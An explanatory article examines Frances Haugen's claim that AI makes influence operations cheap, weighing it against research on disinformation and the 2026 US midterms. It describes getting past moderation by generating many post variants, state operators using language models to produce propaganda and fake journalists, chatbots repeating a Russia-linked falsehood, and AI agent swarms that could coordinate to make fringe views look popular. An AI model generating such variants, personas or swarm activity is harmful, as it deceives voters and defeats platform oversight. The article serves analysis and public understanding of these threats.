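# Frances Haugen's claim that AI makes influence operations cheap, and the 2026 US midterms

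## What Haugen said, and what an influence operation is

In the run-up to the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, former Facebook employee Frances Haugen said that a high-quality influence operation had become very cheap to run. An influence operation is an organised, deceptive effort to shape public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Haugen called it an "information operation", which means the same thing here. She added that operators can get past content moderation by altering a post repeatedly until some versions survive. Content moderation is how social media platforms find posts that break their rules and remove them, label them or show them to fewer people.

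Haugen worked at Facebook as a product manager, according to *How Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen became the company's worst nightmare* (Morris, 2021). She took tens of thousands of documents with her, which news outlets began publishing in 2021. The documents showed that the company knew its algorithms were promoting political extremism and worsening teenagers' mental health, according to the summary of a Here & Now radio interview, *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026).

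The 2026 midterm elections, held halfway through the president's term, decided every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, and so which party would control Congress. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) reports that China and Russia aimed disinformation (false or misleading content spread on purpose) at congressional races in 2024. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees said in October 2026 that Russia was doing so again.

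### Where the words come from

Xinhua, China's state news agency, published both of Haugen's remarks on 2 November, the day before the vote, in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). The article gives no date, place, audience or interviewer for them. Haugen spoke to the press often that autumn because Aaron Sorkin's feature film about her disclosures, *The Social Reckoning*, was about to come out. On 5 October she discussed foreign influence operations, among many other topics, on a podcast that the magazine Reason published as *Whistleblower Frances Haugen trashes Facebook's flawed fact-checkers* (2026). She appeared on *Here & Now* on 7 October. October is therefore the most likely month for the remarks, but it is unclear whether they come from either conversation.

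Xinhua put Haugen's remarks directly after a passage on attack advertisements made with AI for American candidates, and its article nowhere mentions foreign influence operations. Yet people familiar with US intelligence had told a Bloomberg reporter that China, Iran and, most aggressively, Russia were active online around the midterms (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). As a Chinese state agency, Xinhua had an obvious interest in presenting the problem as a domestic American one, which could have affected which of Haugen's sentences it printed and what it left out around them. There is less reason to doubt that she said them, since the first closely resembles what she told an interviewer at a conference in California in August 2024, that AI "accelerates the ability to run really efficient influence operations" (Security Boulevard, 2024, *Facebook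 Whistleblower Fears Election Abuse*).

Neither of the sentences that Xinhua quotes contains the word "AI", but the article is about AI and Haugen had made the connection explicitly in 2024, so it is reasonable to read her 2026 remarks as a claim about AI. This is still an interpretation, and it matters most for the remark about altering posts, because people were rewording posts to get around filters long before machines could do it for them.

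### Three claims

Haugen says in her first sentence that an influence operation is now "super, super cheap" and has "quality that was impossible in 2016", the year in which Russian operatives posed as Americans online during a presidential campaign. Either claim could be true without the other. A flood of clumsy, obviously fake posts would be cheap but bad, while a wealthy state might now be able to produce material that nobody could have made in 2016 and still pay a great deal for it. If Haugen is right about both, groups with very little money can do what once took a government's budget.

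She did not explain what she meant by quality. For text, the relevant tool is the language model, an AI system such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude that is trained on large amounts of text and writes, translates and rewrites on request. A foreign operator can use one to produce fluent, idiomatic English without employing anyone who speaks it. But "impossible" is a strong word for that, since in 2016 an operator with money could hire good writers. The word fits video better, because ten years ago almost nobody could make a convincing deepfake, which is synthetic footage of a real person saying things that person never said. In the weeks before the 2026 vote, Meduza reported, deepfaked celebrities were telling Americans not to vote for Democrats.

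Haugen's remaining claim is about moderation. Xinhua paraphrases her as saying that people who spread disinformation can get around the rules, and quotes her explanation that they can "keep tweaking the post a little bit" each time and "some of them are going to get through". She doesn't say what proportion of these altered versions, or variants, get through, but some may be enough if variants cost almost nothing to produce. Suppose that a platform's filter stops 95 of every 100 posts. An operator who writes 20 variants by hand can expect one to get through, while an operator who has a language model write 2,000 can expect 100. These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that the platform doesn't use the variants it has caught to detect later ones.

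The claim about moderation therefore depends on the claim about price, but also on how a platform recognises a bad post. A small change in wording defeats a system that looks for exact matches, but may make no difference to one that looks at meaning or at the accounts doing the posting. "Get through" is also ambiguous, since a platform may leave a post up but show it to hardly anyone.

In the remarks Xinhua quoted, Haugen gave no price for an operation, in 2016 or now, and no estimate of how many variants survive. She named no operation that a reader could check her claims against, and she did not say that any of this material would change a vote. An operation can be cheap, polished and hard to filter even if almost nobody sees it, or if everybody who sees it votes as they would have done anyway. Xinhua, not Haugen, asserted in the same article that AI-driven disinformation was "flooding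 voters' feeds".

Other writers make the same distinction. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, published an analysis in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026). According to the summary above it, generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns. The summary leaves open whether those campaigns influence public opinion. Someone could accept both of Haugen's sentences and still think the effect on an election is close to zero.

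### What counts as an influence operation

An influence operation is organised, so a private citizen who posts strange theories because he believes them is not running one. Haugen made this distinction in 2024, when she said the problem was people's ability to use AI to multiply misleading and divisive material, not "your whacky uncle with the strange ideas".

The people behind an influence operation also hide their identity. This excludes most of the AI-made political material that Americans saw in 2026, because much of it was campaign advertising. Xinhua described one advertisement with an invented picture of Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". It was plainly meant to damage him. But when a sponsor puts its name to such an advertisement, as American campaign law generally requires, voters can find out who is behind the attack,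 so it is not an influence operation in the sense used here. In October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, said it had identified 220 advertisements made with AI, worth more than $137 million, against $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. The group thought even the new figure was almost certainly too low, because the use of AI is hard to detect. The increase shows how quickly campaigns took up the technology, but it is not evidence that covert operations became more common or cheaper, although Xinhua presented Haugen's remark alongside it.

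Hiding the source of a message is a different deception from lying about the facts. An operator abroad who poses as a nurse in Ohio and posts only accurate news stories about hospital closures is taking part in an influence operation without spreading disinformation. A politician's deliberate lie in a speech is disinformation, but because everyone can see who is speaking, it is not an influence operation. Influence operations and disinformation often go together, and in Xinhua's account of her remarks, Haugen moves directly from one to the other.

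Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* defines misinformation as incorrect information that people share without intending to deceive anyone. A video that is disinformation when the operator uploads it becomes misinformation when a viewer who believes it sends it to a friend. Operators want viewers to share it this way because the friend is hearing from somebody they know.

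### The stages of an operation

An influence operation has roughly five stages: planning, building personas and accounts, making content, distributing it, and getting real people to pick it up. Cheaper writing and video help with some stages far more than others.

In planning, the operators choose an aim, an audience and a story. Drozdiak reported that US adversaries had been using software such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns abroad. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said the tools can also help foreign actors identify audiences to target and work out how to make their interference more effective. US officials and researchers worried that the same methods would appear in the midterms, though in mid-October it was not clear that anyone was yet using them there. Haugen did not mention planning in her quoted remarks.

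Next the operators invent personas, the false identities behind fake accounts, and give each one a name, a face and some history. One network that the platform X took down had 200,000 accounts, according to *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). A language model can write a biography for every account, but it cannot by itself supply the phone numbers and e-mail addresses that platforms ask for at registration, or make a month-old account look ten years old. Haugen did not mention this stage either.

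Haugen's claims about price and quality fit content production best. Generative AI directly does the work of this stage, which is writing posts, faking news reports and producing videos. Taken literally, her claim was broader, since she spoke of running a whole operation cheaply. If content accounts for a third of an operation's spending, getting it free cuts the total by only a third, because the accounts and distribution cost as much as before.

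Distribution means putting the content in front of people. Operators post it from their own accounts, have other fake accounts repeat it, pay for promotion, or hope that a platform's recommendation system will spread it. Platforms also moderate content at this stage, sometimes before a post appears and sometimes days afterwards, so Haugen's remark about tweaking applies here. A post that survives moderation may still find no audience. Its reach, meaning the number of real people who see it, depends on who follows the account, who shares the post and how the platform ranks it. In the Reason interview, Haugen argued that the trouble with social media is caused less by bad content alone than by design choices that reward virality, but her two sentences in Xinhua don't discuss this.

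The last stage is pickup, when people outside the operation start repeating the story or looking into it. Researchers at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub have tried to measure this for Storm-1516, researchers' name for a Russian operation that stages fabricated news stories and videos. They tracked invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, through social media and into Google searches, which suggest that real people became curious about them. Jackson and Hendrix, introducing an interview with two of the researchers, write that Russian operations now try to change what people talk about and rarely try to change what they believe. A story can get people talking even if they don't believe it.

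Pickup no longer requires a person. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate there, of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Its author, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, thinks this repetition lends a kind of credibility that no social media post could match. Haugen's two remarks cover making a fake and getting it past a platform's filters. They don't cover this later stage, which depended on how the two companies' chatbots choose and check their sources.

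## Haugen's argument and the experience behind it

In her 2026 remarks, Haugen summarizes an argument she has been developing since 2021. Even when people wrote every post, she says, Facebook's systems caught only a small part of what broke its rules, and the company had too few investigators for the espionage cases it already knew about. Platforms have since cut the staff who did this work. AI now lets an operator produce any number of convincing posts, each worded slightly differently, so a defence that judges posts one at a time falls further behind. She therefore argues that platforms should change how posts spread and that outsiders should be able to check whether the changes work.

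### Two years inside Facebook

Haugen was a product manager, though news outlets disagree about her job. Xinhua calls her a former data engineer. On 5 October 2021, the day she testified to a Senate subcommittee, one report from Michigan Public (2021) called her a product manager, while a photo caption in Michigan Public's *Here are 4 key points from the Facebook whistleblower's testimony* (2021) called her a data scientist. According to the official record of the hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), Haugen called herself a product manager, and the chairman introduced her as lead product manager of the civic misinformation team. "Engineer" fits her degree in electrical and computer engineering. A product manager decides what a team should build and in what order, so Haugen would have known what a detection system was supposed to catch and how many people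 worked on it, even though others wrote the code.

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019, after working mostly on search and recommendation systems at companies including Google and Pinterest. Fortune (2021) reported that she had asked to work against misinformation because she had lost a friend to online conspiracy theories. After journalists discovered in 2016 that people in Macedonia were running fake news sites for profit, which Facebook had missed, the company had built up a group called Civic Integrity to protect elections.

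Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity after the 2020 election. In *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022), Haugen said that she contacted Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, the same day. According to Senator Brian Schatz's summary at the hearing, the company replied that it had distributed the group's duties among other departments. Haugen answered that her own team of seven, most of whom had come from Civic Integrity, all left within six weeks of one another, six months after the reorganisation. Some moved to other parts of Facebook and others left the company. Their departure is good evidence that the specialists had lost confidence in the new arrangement, but weaker evidence that elections were less safe, because people also leave after successful reorganisations.

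In her last post, she worked in counter-espionage alongside former FBI agents. She told the senators that this team could handle only a third of the cases it knew about at any time, and that even a basic automatic detector would have found many more. She said understaffing quietly discouraged teams from building better detectors. Spying on people through a platform is different from posing as voters on it, but both require investigators to trace hidden accounts back to whoever runs them. If investigators' time is the bottleneck, cheaper operations make the shortage worse. If the number of known cases tripled while the staff stayed the same, a team that had handled one case in three would handle one in nine.

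Haugen left Facebook in May 2021 with 21,000 internal documents, according to *‘We are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents’* (Pascual, 2026). She had photographed them one by one. She said in *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’* (Cadwalladr, 2026) that she had collected probably half or more of them in a couple of weeks. Many came from teams she had never worked on.

### What the documents showed about moderation

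Citing these documents, Haugen told the senators that Facebook caught 3 to 5% of hate speech and that its automated systems would never catch more than 10 to 20%. Facebook had told advertisers that it took down all the hate speech it found, which Haugen called untrue. Facebook's statement could be literally true even if her figure was right, because it covered only the hate speech the company found.

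Facebook preferred a different measure, prevalence, which is the share of all views that go to rule-breaking posts. A platform that misses 95 of every 100 hateful posts has a very low removal rate, but its prevalence can also be low if hardly anybody sees those 95. Figures for hate speech are also an imperfect guide to influence operations, because hate speech is often recognisable from its words, while a post by a made-up nurse in Ohio may break no rule except the one against fake accounts.

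Moderation was weakest outside English. Haugen told the Senate that she believed about 87% of Facebook's spending against misinformation went on English, although only about 9% of users spoke it. In Ethiopia, she said, the company's safety systems covered two of the country's six languages. She told Matsakis, in *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen on what social media companies are still hiding*, that this happens because companies have to rewrite these systems for each language and don't find it cost-effective for the smaller ones. The people this leaves exposed often have no alternative to Facebook. In a talk at Cambridge, MCTD's *Frances Haugen* (2022), she said that for most of the world's languages 80 or 90% of the content is available only there.

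EconoTimes' *Haugen’s 2021 Facebook Claims Put Engagement Incentives Under Scrutiny* reports that Facebook defended its record by saying that more than 35,000 people and more than 40 teams had worked on safety for the 2020 US election. That is a large staff, but the figures cover a single election in the company's home country and don't measure how much the staff caught.

The language gap matters less for the midterms than for elections elsewhere, because Facebook spent most of its moderation money on English, which most American voters read. AI could still widen the gap. A language model lets an operator write in Norwegian or Amharic at little extra cost, and a platform with no working moderation system for that language has no way to stop what the operator posts, although platforms can use the same models to read it.

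Facebook's actions around the 2020 election also best explain Haugen's later proposals. Before the vote, Facebook changed its settings so that posts would go viral less easily. According to Haugen, it then restored the old settings because it wanted its growth back, and had to "break the glass" and bring the safeguards back on 6 January 2021, when supporters of President Trump stormed the Capitol. By her account, Facebook said it had removed the safeguards because they affected free speech. She called this a false choice, since the measures had slowed posts down without anyone judging what was in them. Her account of the company's motive is open to dispute, but Facebook evidently had tools that didn't depend on recognising a bad post, and it used them when it was most worried.

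Earlier in 2020 Facebook had faced a similar decision about part of its ranking formula, which favoured posts likely to prompt further comments and reshares. Staff called this part "downstream MSI", after the company's term "meaningful social interactions". Internal research had found that it increased the spread of hate speech, misinformation and violent content. Haugen testified that in April Zuckerberg declined to remove it, even in countries at risk of violence, if that would lower the company's overall MSI figure. She and Horwitz suspected he did so because employees' bonuses depended on the figure, but she stressed that this was only their interpretation.

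That summer, when rioting began in the United States, Facebook did switch off downstream MSI, but only for posts about health and civic affairs. This sensible change relied on software to identify those posts, and the software was bad at it. Haugen said that 80 to 90% of this sensitive material still went through the old ranking.

Facebook's representatives rejected the broader accusation. At a hearing the week before, Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, was asked whether it ever went ahead with a harmful change because it would bring growth or revenue. She replied that this had not been her experience at all. Fortune reported that the company also said the evidence did not support the idea that social media was the primary cause of polarisation. Haugen's documents don't refute that, because a ranking system can reward divisive posts without being the main reason people are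 divided.

### What she added in 2026

Haugen was warning about AI and influence operations at least three years before the midterms. Shortly before her memoir came out in 2023, she told Matsakis that generative AI would "pour gasoline on the worst problems of social platforms", because it could produce operations that look like real human beings. Before the 2024 presidential election, she told the New Statesman that she was extremely worried about the vote. Many of the employees who had worked against misinformation in 2020 had quit, and AI added another risk.

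In the August 2024 interview with Security Boulevard in which she said that AI "accelerates" influence operations, Haugen was just as concerned about the people trying to counter them. Two weeks earlier, Facebook's parent company, Meta, had closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow which public posts were spreading on its platforms and which accounts were pushing them. Meta offered a replacement, the Meta Content Library, but mainly to academic and non-profit researchers. With fewer people able to search the posts, outsiders have a harder time establishing whether a false story has appeared in 20 versions or 2,000. Haugen also pointed to layoffs that had severely reduced Meta's moderation and privacy teams.

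Haugen's remarks in Xinhua are about the attackers. She added the comparison with 2016, the claim that a good operation now costs very little, and an explanation of how posts get past moderation. In 2024 she said that AI helps people "amplify and multiply" misinformation, which is a point about volume. The 2026 remark about tweaking is more precise because it explains why volume might defeat a filter. The older version is easier to test, though, since readers can confirm that Meta closed a tool on 14 August 2024 but can't check "super, super cheap" without a figure.

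Haugen still blamed the platforms. In June 2026 she told El País that Meta had hired many people and built many safety systems in the two years after her disclosures. But after Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, she said, he fired its whole safety and moderation team, and other companies learned that there was no penalty for doing the same. She concluded that "we may be worse off today", which is more cautious than the interview's headline.

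That autumn she also talked to Reason about children's safety and Facebook's role in recommending extreme content. The theme of her conversation with Here & Now was that helping whistleblowers is the best hope of reining in AI. Her view of AI and influence operations has been consistent since 2023, but she has not published a detailed case for it.

### Slowing posts down instead of judging them

In the conversation that Hendrix published, Haugen said that removing bad posts one by one "doesn't work and doesn't scale". She instead proposes changes that apply to every post. Platforms could require people to open a link before resharing it, which she said Twitter had found significantly reduces misinformation. They could also show people more of what they asked for and less of what an algorithm predicts they will react to. She would also end engagement-based ranking, which puts the posts most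 likely to draw clicks, comments and reshares at the top.

Her point about variants supports this approach. If a filter misses each version of a post independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* versions gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In the earlier example of a filter that stops 95 of every 100 posts, that chance is 5% for one version, about 64% for 20 and more than 99% for 100. If the platform cuts the filter's miss rate to a tenth, the operator can restore roughly the same odds by making ten times as many versions, which is easy with a language model.

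An operator would hardly need variants, however, at the detection rates Haugen reported for hate speech. A system that catches at most 20% of posts lets at least four out of five through on the first attempt. Repeatedly tweaking a post is worth the effort only against a much better filter than the ones she described in 2021, or one that has already learned to block a particular message.

A rule about sharing doesn't require the platform to understand the post, so rewording the post 2,000 times doesn't get around the rule. Small obstacles can also have large effects, because posts spread in chains. If each person who sees a post causes, on average, 0.9 other people to see it, one initial view leads to ten views in total. If a new rule lowers 0.9 to 0.8, the total falls to five. These invented numbers illustrate why Haugen expects so much from a step as minor as an extra click.

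If the rule halves the length of each chain, operators can start twice as many, provided they have enough accounts. They can also program fake accounts to open links before sharing them. The rule would slow accurate stories as well as false ones, which makes Facebook's free-speech objection harder to dismiss than Haugen suggests, even though no posts would be removed. A sharing rule on a social network also would not have stopped the chatbots that repeated falsehoods about James Talarico in October.

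The companies have reasons to resist. Haugen testified that requiring a click before resharing slightly reduces growth, and that reshares make up 35% of what people see in some countries. By her account, Facebook argues that people would get more spam and enjoy the site less if it stopped choosing posts for them. She disputes this. She also argues that a less toxic platform might be more profitable after five or ten years because fewer people would leave, though she concedes that nobody can test that prediction.

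For this reason she puts transparency first. *Statement of Frances Haugen* (Haugen, 2021) called for full access to data for research that Facebook does not direct, and compared the existing situation to regulating cars by watching them drive down the highway. At the hearing she also proposed a dedicated federal oversight body where people with experience inside the companies could work. She wanted Congress to amend Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so that it would no longer cover a company's own ranking decisions. Two months later she said that Facebook should have to disclose which languages its safety systems support, according to Arab News' *Facebook whistleblower says transparency needed to fix social media ills* (2021).

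Haugen isn't satisfied with the reports that platforms publish voluntarily, because the companies choose what to measure. She told Matsakis that a list of the posts seen by the most people is very different from a list of the posts with the most views, and that Facebook's report on its most viewed content covered only the United States, where it spends the most on safety. She had higher hopes for the European Union's Digital Services Act, which she said would give the public a right to ask questions and get answers. Three years later she told El País that Europe had not fully used its powers.

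Data of this kind would also settle much of the argument about variants. A platform could report how many altered copies of a known false story its systems missed and how many people saw them. Haugen cannot supply those numbers. She knows first-hand about the counter-espionage backlog and the break-up of Civic Integrity, and has documents for much of the rest. But she left Facebook a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and when she told the Senate that Facebook's AI was failing, she meant software for detecting bad posts, not for writing them. Her claims about operators using language models are therefore inferences from how the defences performed in 2021, and by her own account those defences have since been strengthened and then cut back.

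## The argument that cheap production changes little

Many researchers accept that AI has made false content cheaper to produce but still expect little to change. They argue that operators always had enough content and struggled instead to find people who would look at it and believe it. A language model can write 1,000 posts as easily as ten, but all 1,000 compete for the same readers' time, and readers have no more reason to trust them.

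Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made this case in *Misinformation reloaded?*, within a year of ChatGPT's release. They wrote that operators were held back by the "cost of reaching people with misinformation, rather than the cost of creating it". They use "misinformation" for any false content, deliberate or not, so their argument covers most influence operations. It fits less well when an operator posts accurate stories under a false identity.

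### More false content than people want

Cheaper production should spread more falsehood only if people want more than they can find, or if producers can't keep up with demand. Simon, Altay and Mercier saw no evidence of either. Lying took little effort long before AI, and the internet already holds a great deal of false material that nobody notices. The average user consumes very little of it. A small group, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, seeks it out and consumes most of it. Conspiracy theories are as easy to find online in one country as in another, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries. Since access is the same, differences in demand probably explain this.

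The three researchers also cite a rough calculation about quality. Because people see so much more reliable news than false news, AI would have to raise the appeal of false content 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable content before false content made up a larger share of what people read. If someone reads 50 reliable articles for every false one, and AI makes reliable articles 1% more attractive, that person reads an extra half an article, and false articles would have to become 50% more attractive to match it. The point is fair for everyone's total reading, but an operator usually wants one story to take hold in one group of people, and can manage that while the total hardly changes.

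Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, returned to the question after the 2023 and 2024 elections and argued that the main bottleneck is attention. They conceded that AI can produce convincing fakes, and that cheaper production probably helps liars more than newsrooms, which have reputations to protect. But they thought audiences judge a video largely by who shares it. A poor smartphone video shared by the BBC has far more impact than a flawless video shared by an ordinary user, and AI can do little to make that user more trusted.

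Some of the biggest false stories of 2024 fit this account. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, published that December, the security expert Bruce Schneier said that AI had not driven two of the main false stories of the campaign's last weeks, the invented claims about pet-eating and the falsehoods about federal relief after two hurricanes. In *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, Schneier describes sharing as a form of social signalling. If people share a story to show which side they are on, it doesn't need to be well made.

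Reaching people who already agree may still do harm, because an operation meant to make one party's voters angrier doesn't have to convert anyone. Another researcher, Daniel Schiff, told PolitiFact that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring up "partisan animus" and cementing false views of candidates.

Later events have supported the claim about trust less well. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers who track Storm-1516, said the stories read so authentically that legitimate outlets were publishing them. OpenAI rated this campaign and a Russian one at 4 and 5 on a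 six-point severity scale. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact.

The Iranian operatives used AI to exploit readers' trust in a newspaper. The false story about James Talarico gained credibility in a similar way when Google's and Microsoft's chatbots repeated it. AI evidently helped with distribution here as well as with writing, though Simon and Altay could answer that small outlets have few readers and that OpenAI caught the Iranians.

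### What 78 deepfakes would have cost without AI

In December 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compared the fears about AI with that year's elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They took all 78 cases from WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI to make political content around the world. They judged whether each case was meant to deceive and, if it was, estimated what similar content would have cost to make without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

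Thirty-nine of the 78 cases involved no deceptive intent. Candidates and their supporters mostly wanted better campaign material, and one California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, leaving 35 attempts at political deception worldwide. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that making any of the deceptive items without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars.

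They also found that ordinary editing was far more common than the use of AI. Somebody slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, somebody cut the word "not" out of a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, which made him appear to predict victory for the prime minister, Narendra Modi. The News Literacy Project, which documented falsehoods about the 2024 US election, recorded seven times as many such edits, known as "cheap fakes", as AI-made items. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one.

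In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the primary. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a human impersonator would have done about as well, since the call was a fixed recording. The New Orleans street magician who made it said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, PolitiFact reported. Kapoor and Narayanan's study priced single items, for which saving a few hundred dollars hardly matters. Haugen is talking about large numbers of variants, for which the savings matter a great deal. For example, 5,000 recordings that each mention the listener's own town would cost $1.5 million at $300 apiece, but only $5,000 at $1 apiece.

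The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million, far more than the call cost to produce. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) bases its explanation mainly on risks of this kind, and disputes the emphasis that Simon, Kapoor and their co-authors place on quality, cost and distribution. It finds that influencers and political consultants tend to use AI openly, or to promote someone, because this limits their legal and reputational risk. If so, there may have been few deceptive deepfakes in 2024 partly because people feared penalties or damage to their reputations, though an operator in St Petersburg has much less to fear from an American regulator.

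The database also includes only cases that somebody noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that entries may be missing, though they note that a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which began in September 2023, had only 133 entries. A fake video of a candidate is much more likely to be listed than a comment that a language model has reworded for 2,000 accounts. The study is therefore good evidence that AI videos did not transform the 2024 elections, but weak evidence about the practice Haugen describes.

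### Platforms and audiences since 2016

Even the Russian operation of 2016 looks feeble by some measures. Facebook identified about 3,000 political advertisements from some 470 fake accounts, which had spent $100,000 on them over two years. Reason's *U.S. Voters Are 'Vulnerable' to 'Foreign Manipulation,' No Matter How Inept*, an opinion piece from 2022, singled out one showing Satan arm-wrestling Jesus over the election. Facebook displayed it 71 times, and it got 14 clicks. That ad is an extreme example. The New York Times reported that fake accounts had reached millions of voters on the big platforms, although "reached" here means only that those people could have seen a post.

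By 2022 several Russian campaigns had turned to small sites with little moderation, such as Gab and Parler. The magazine Reason mocked one persona there, "Nora Berka", who had more than 8,000 followers but got little response to most of her posts. The move suggests that the large platforms had improved their defences, since operators would probably not have left Facebook's larger audience for Gab's if Facebook had still been easy to use.

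Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, went further in 2024 and declared that influence campaigns had "stopped working" because social networks had become "less susceptible to 2016-style attacks" and because "no one likes AI slop", meaning the filler that machines now produce in bulk.

The first reason reflects a change in what platforms look for. They can find a fake network by how its accounts behave, such as posting at the same moments or sharing a device. Simon and Altay wrote in 2025 that platforms had a fairly good record against large operations and that investigators frequently detected and publicised them.

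*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report by Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, found that AI had brought faster and larger influence operations, rather than the more sophisticated ones researchers had expected. Sadek told NBC News, in *Some of the largest online propaganda campaigns are using 'AI slop'*, that a lot of the output was "low-quality, cheap AI slop" and that the vast majority of such campaigns' posts on Western platforms got little or no attention, as had been the case before AI. In November 2025, then, operators were producing content as cheaply as Haugen describes, but often not of the quality she describes.

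Haugen would answer that platforms have since dismantled much of what they built. She has a point about X and about Meta's closure of CrowdTangle, but both changes came before or around the time Newton was writing, so they don't by themselves overturn Newton's conclusion, though they make it harder to check. Dean Jackson, introducing his interview with the Clemson researchers (Jackson and Hendrix), said the US government may also have given up much of its capacity to monitor influence operations. With fewer people looking, a fall in exposed operations could mean that there are fewer operations or that investigators are missing more of them. Clumsy campaigns are also the easiest to find, so those in Graphika's sample may be clumsier than the field as a whole.

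Operators also adapt. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports that Russia and China are using accounts that behave more like people, partly to avoid platforms' bot detection. The company trains software to find such accounts, so it benefits commercially if they are hard to spot. Still, if operators stop making slop, audiences' dislike of it will not protect against them. By 3 November 2026, Newton was treating the matter as open again, asking in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* whether the old election playbook was working in the age of deepfakes.

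### When one success is enough

Haugen already responds to much of this when she says that "some of them are going to get through". An operator can ignore the fakes that fail. If each one costs *c* dollars to make and *d* dollars to distribute, and catches on with probability *q*, the operator spends an average of (*c* + *d*)/*q* dollars per success.

Suppose AI cuts *c*, the cost of making one fake, from $300 to $1, and one fake in 1,000 catches on. An operator who just posts the fakes might spend $3 distributing each one, so the cost per successful fake would fall from $303,000 to $4,000. An operator who pays influencers $3,000 to push each fake would see that cost fall from $3.3 million to about $3 million, or 9%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how Haugen could be right about some operations and the sceptics about others.

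Sceptics also argue that *q*, the chance that a fake succeeds, won't stay at one in 1,000. Attention is finite, so if operators post ten times as many fakes, each one is less likely to be noticed. If *q* falls to one in 10,000, the extra fakes produce no extra successes.

Small local races are the most plausible exception. Simon and Altay concede that AI content could have a stronger effect in "data voids", subjects on which little information circulates, though they see no reason why it should do better than other content there. A race for county sheriff can be a data void. There may be no local newspaper, and a search for a candidate's name may return so few pages that a single false article appears near the top. If 50 votes decide the race, a tiny effect could change the result. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that their argument about demand may apply best to close, polarised contests in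 which the leading parties are equally able to reach voters, because those voters already have all the partisan material they want. Many local races don't fit that description. But a foreign government has little reason to care who becomes sheriff, so a fake is more likely to come from a local rival, who could probably have afforded the few hundred dollars to make one without AI.

### Models better than those of 2024

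Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that more effective AI disinformation wasn't inevitable, since better tools don't make people want more falsehood. They also listed earlier alarms. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 partly because it feared people would use it to generate misinformation. In 2023, news outlets reported fears of a flood of misinformation when Meta released LLaMA as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how it is used. In 1912, worries about retouched photographs led to a US bill that would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent.

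So many false alarms are a good reason to be sceptical of the next one. But the earlier tools only made content, and the argument from demand is weaker against software that also runs the accounts and talks to people. Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned in a 2023 footnote that chatbots might befriend people on social media and later feed them falsehoods, but they called the idea "entirely speculative" and did not discuss it further.

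Three years later, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) described swarms of AI agents that coordinate, persist and adapt as they run an influence operation. The paper reports no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are doing this at scale, but says the necessary components are improving rapidly and becoming easier to obtain. A swarm could join online communities and make a fringe opinion look popular. This would cut the cost of distribution, which the sceptics say AI doesn't change. Schroeder and colleagues focus mainly on African countries such as Mali and Ethiopia, where weaker institutions may leave people more exposed. Simon, Altay and Mercier had warned that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies.

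### DiResta's position and the points in dispute

Renée DiResta agrees with Haugen that AI gives operators more and better material, but like the sceptics, she doesn't assume it changes public opinion. The opening examples in her October 2026 analysis involve office work more than viral fakes. She describes Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used it to mass-produce articles. Both uses save labour, but we can't tell from either whether readers changed their minds.

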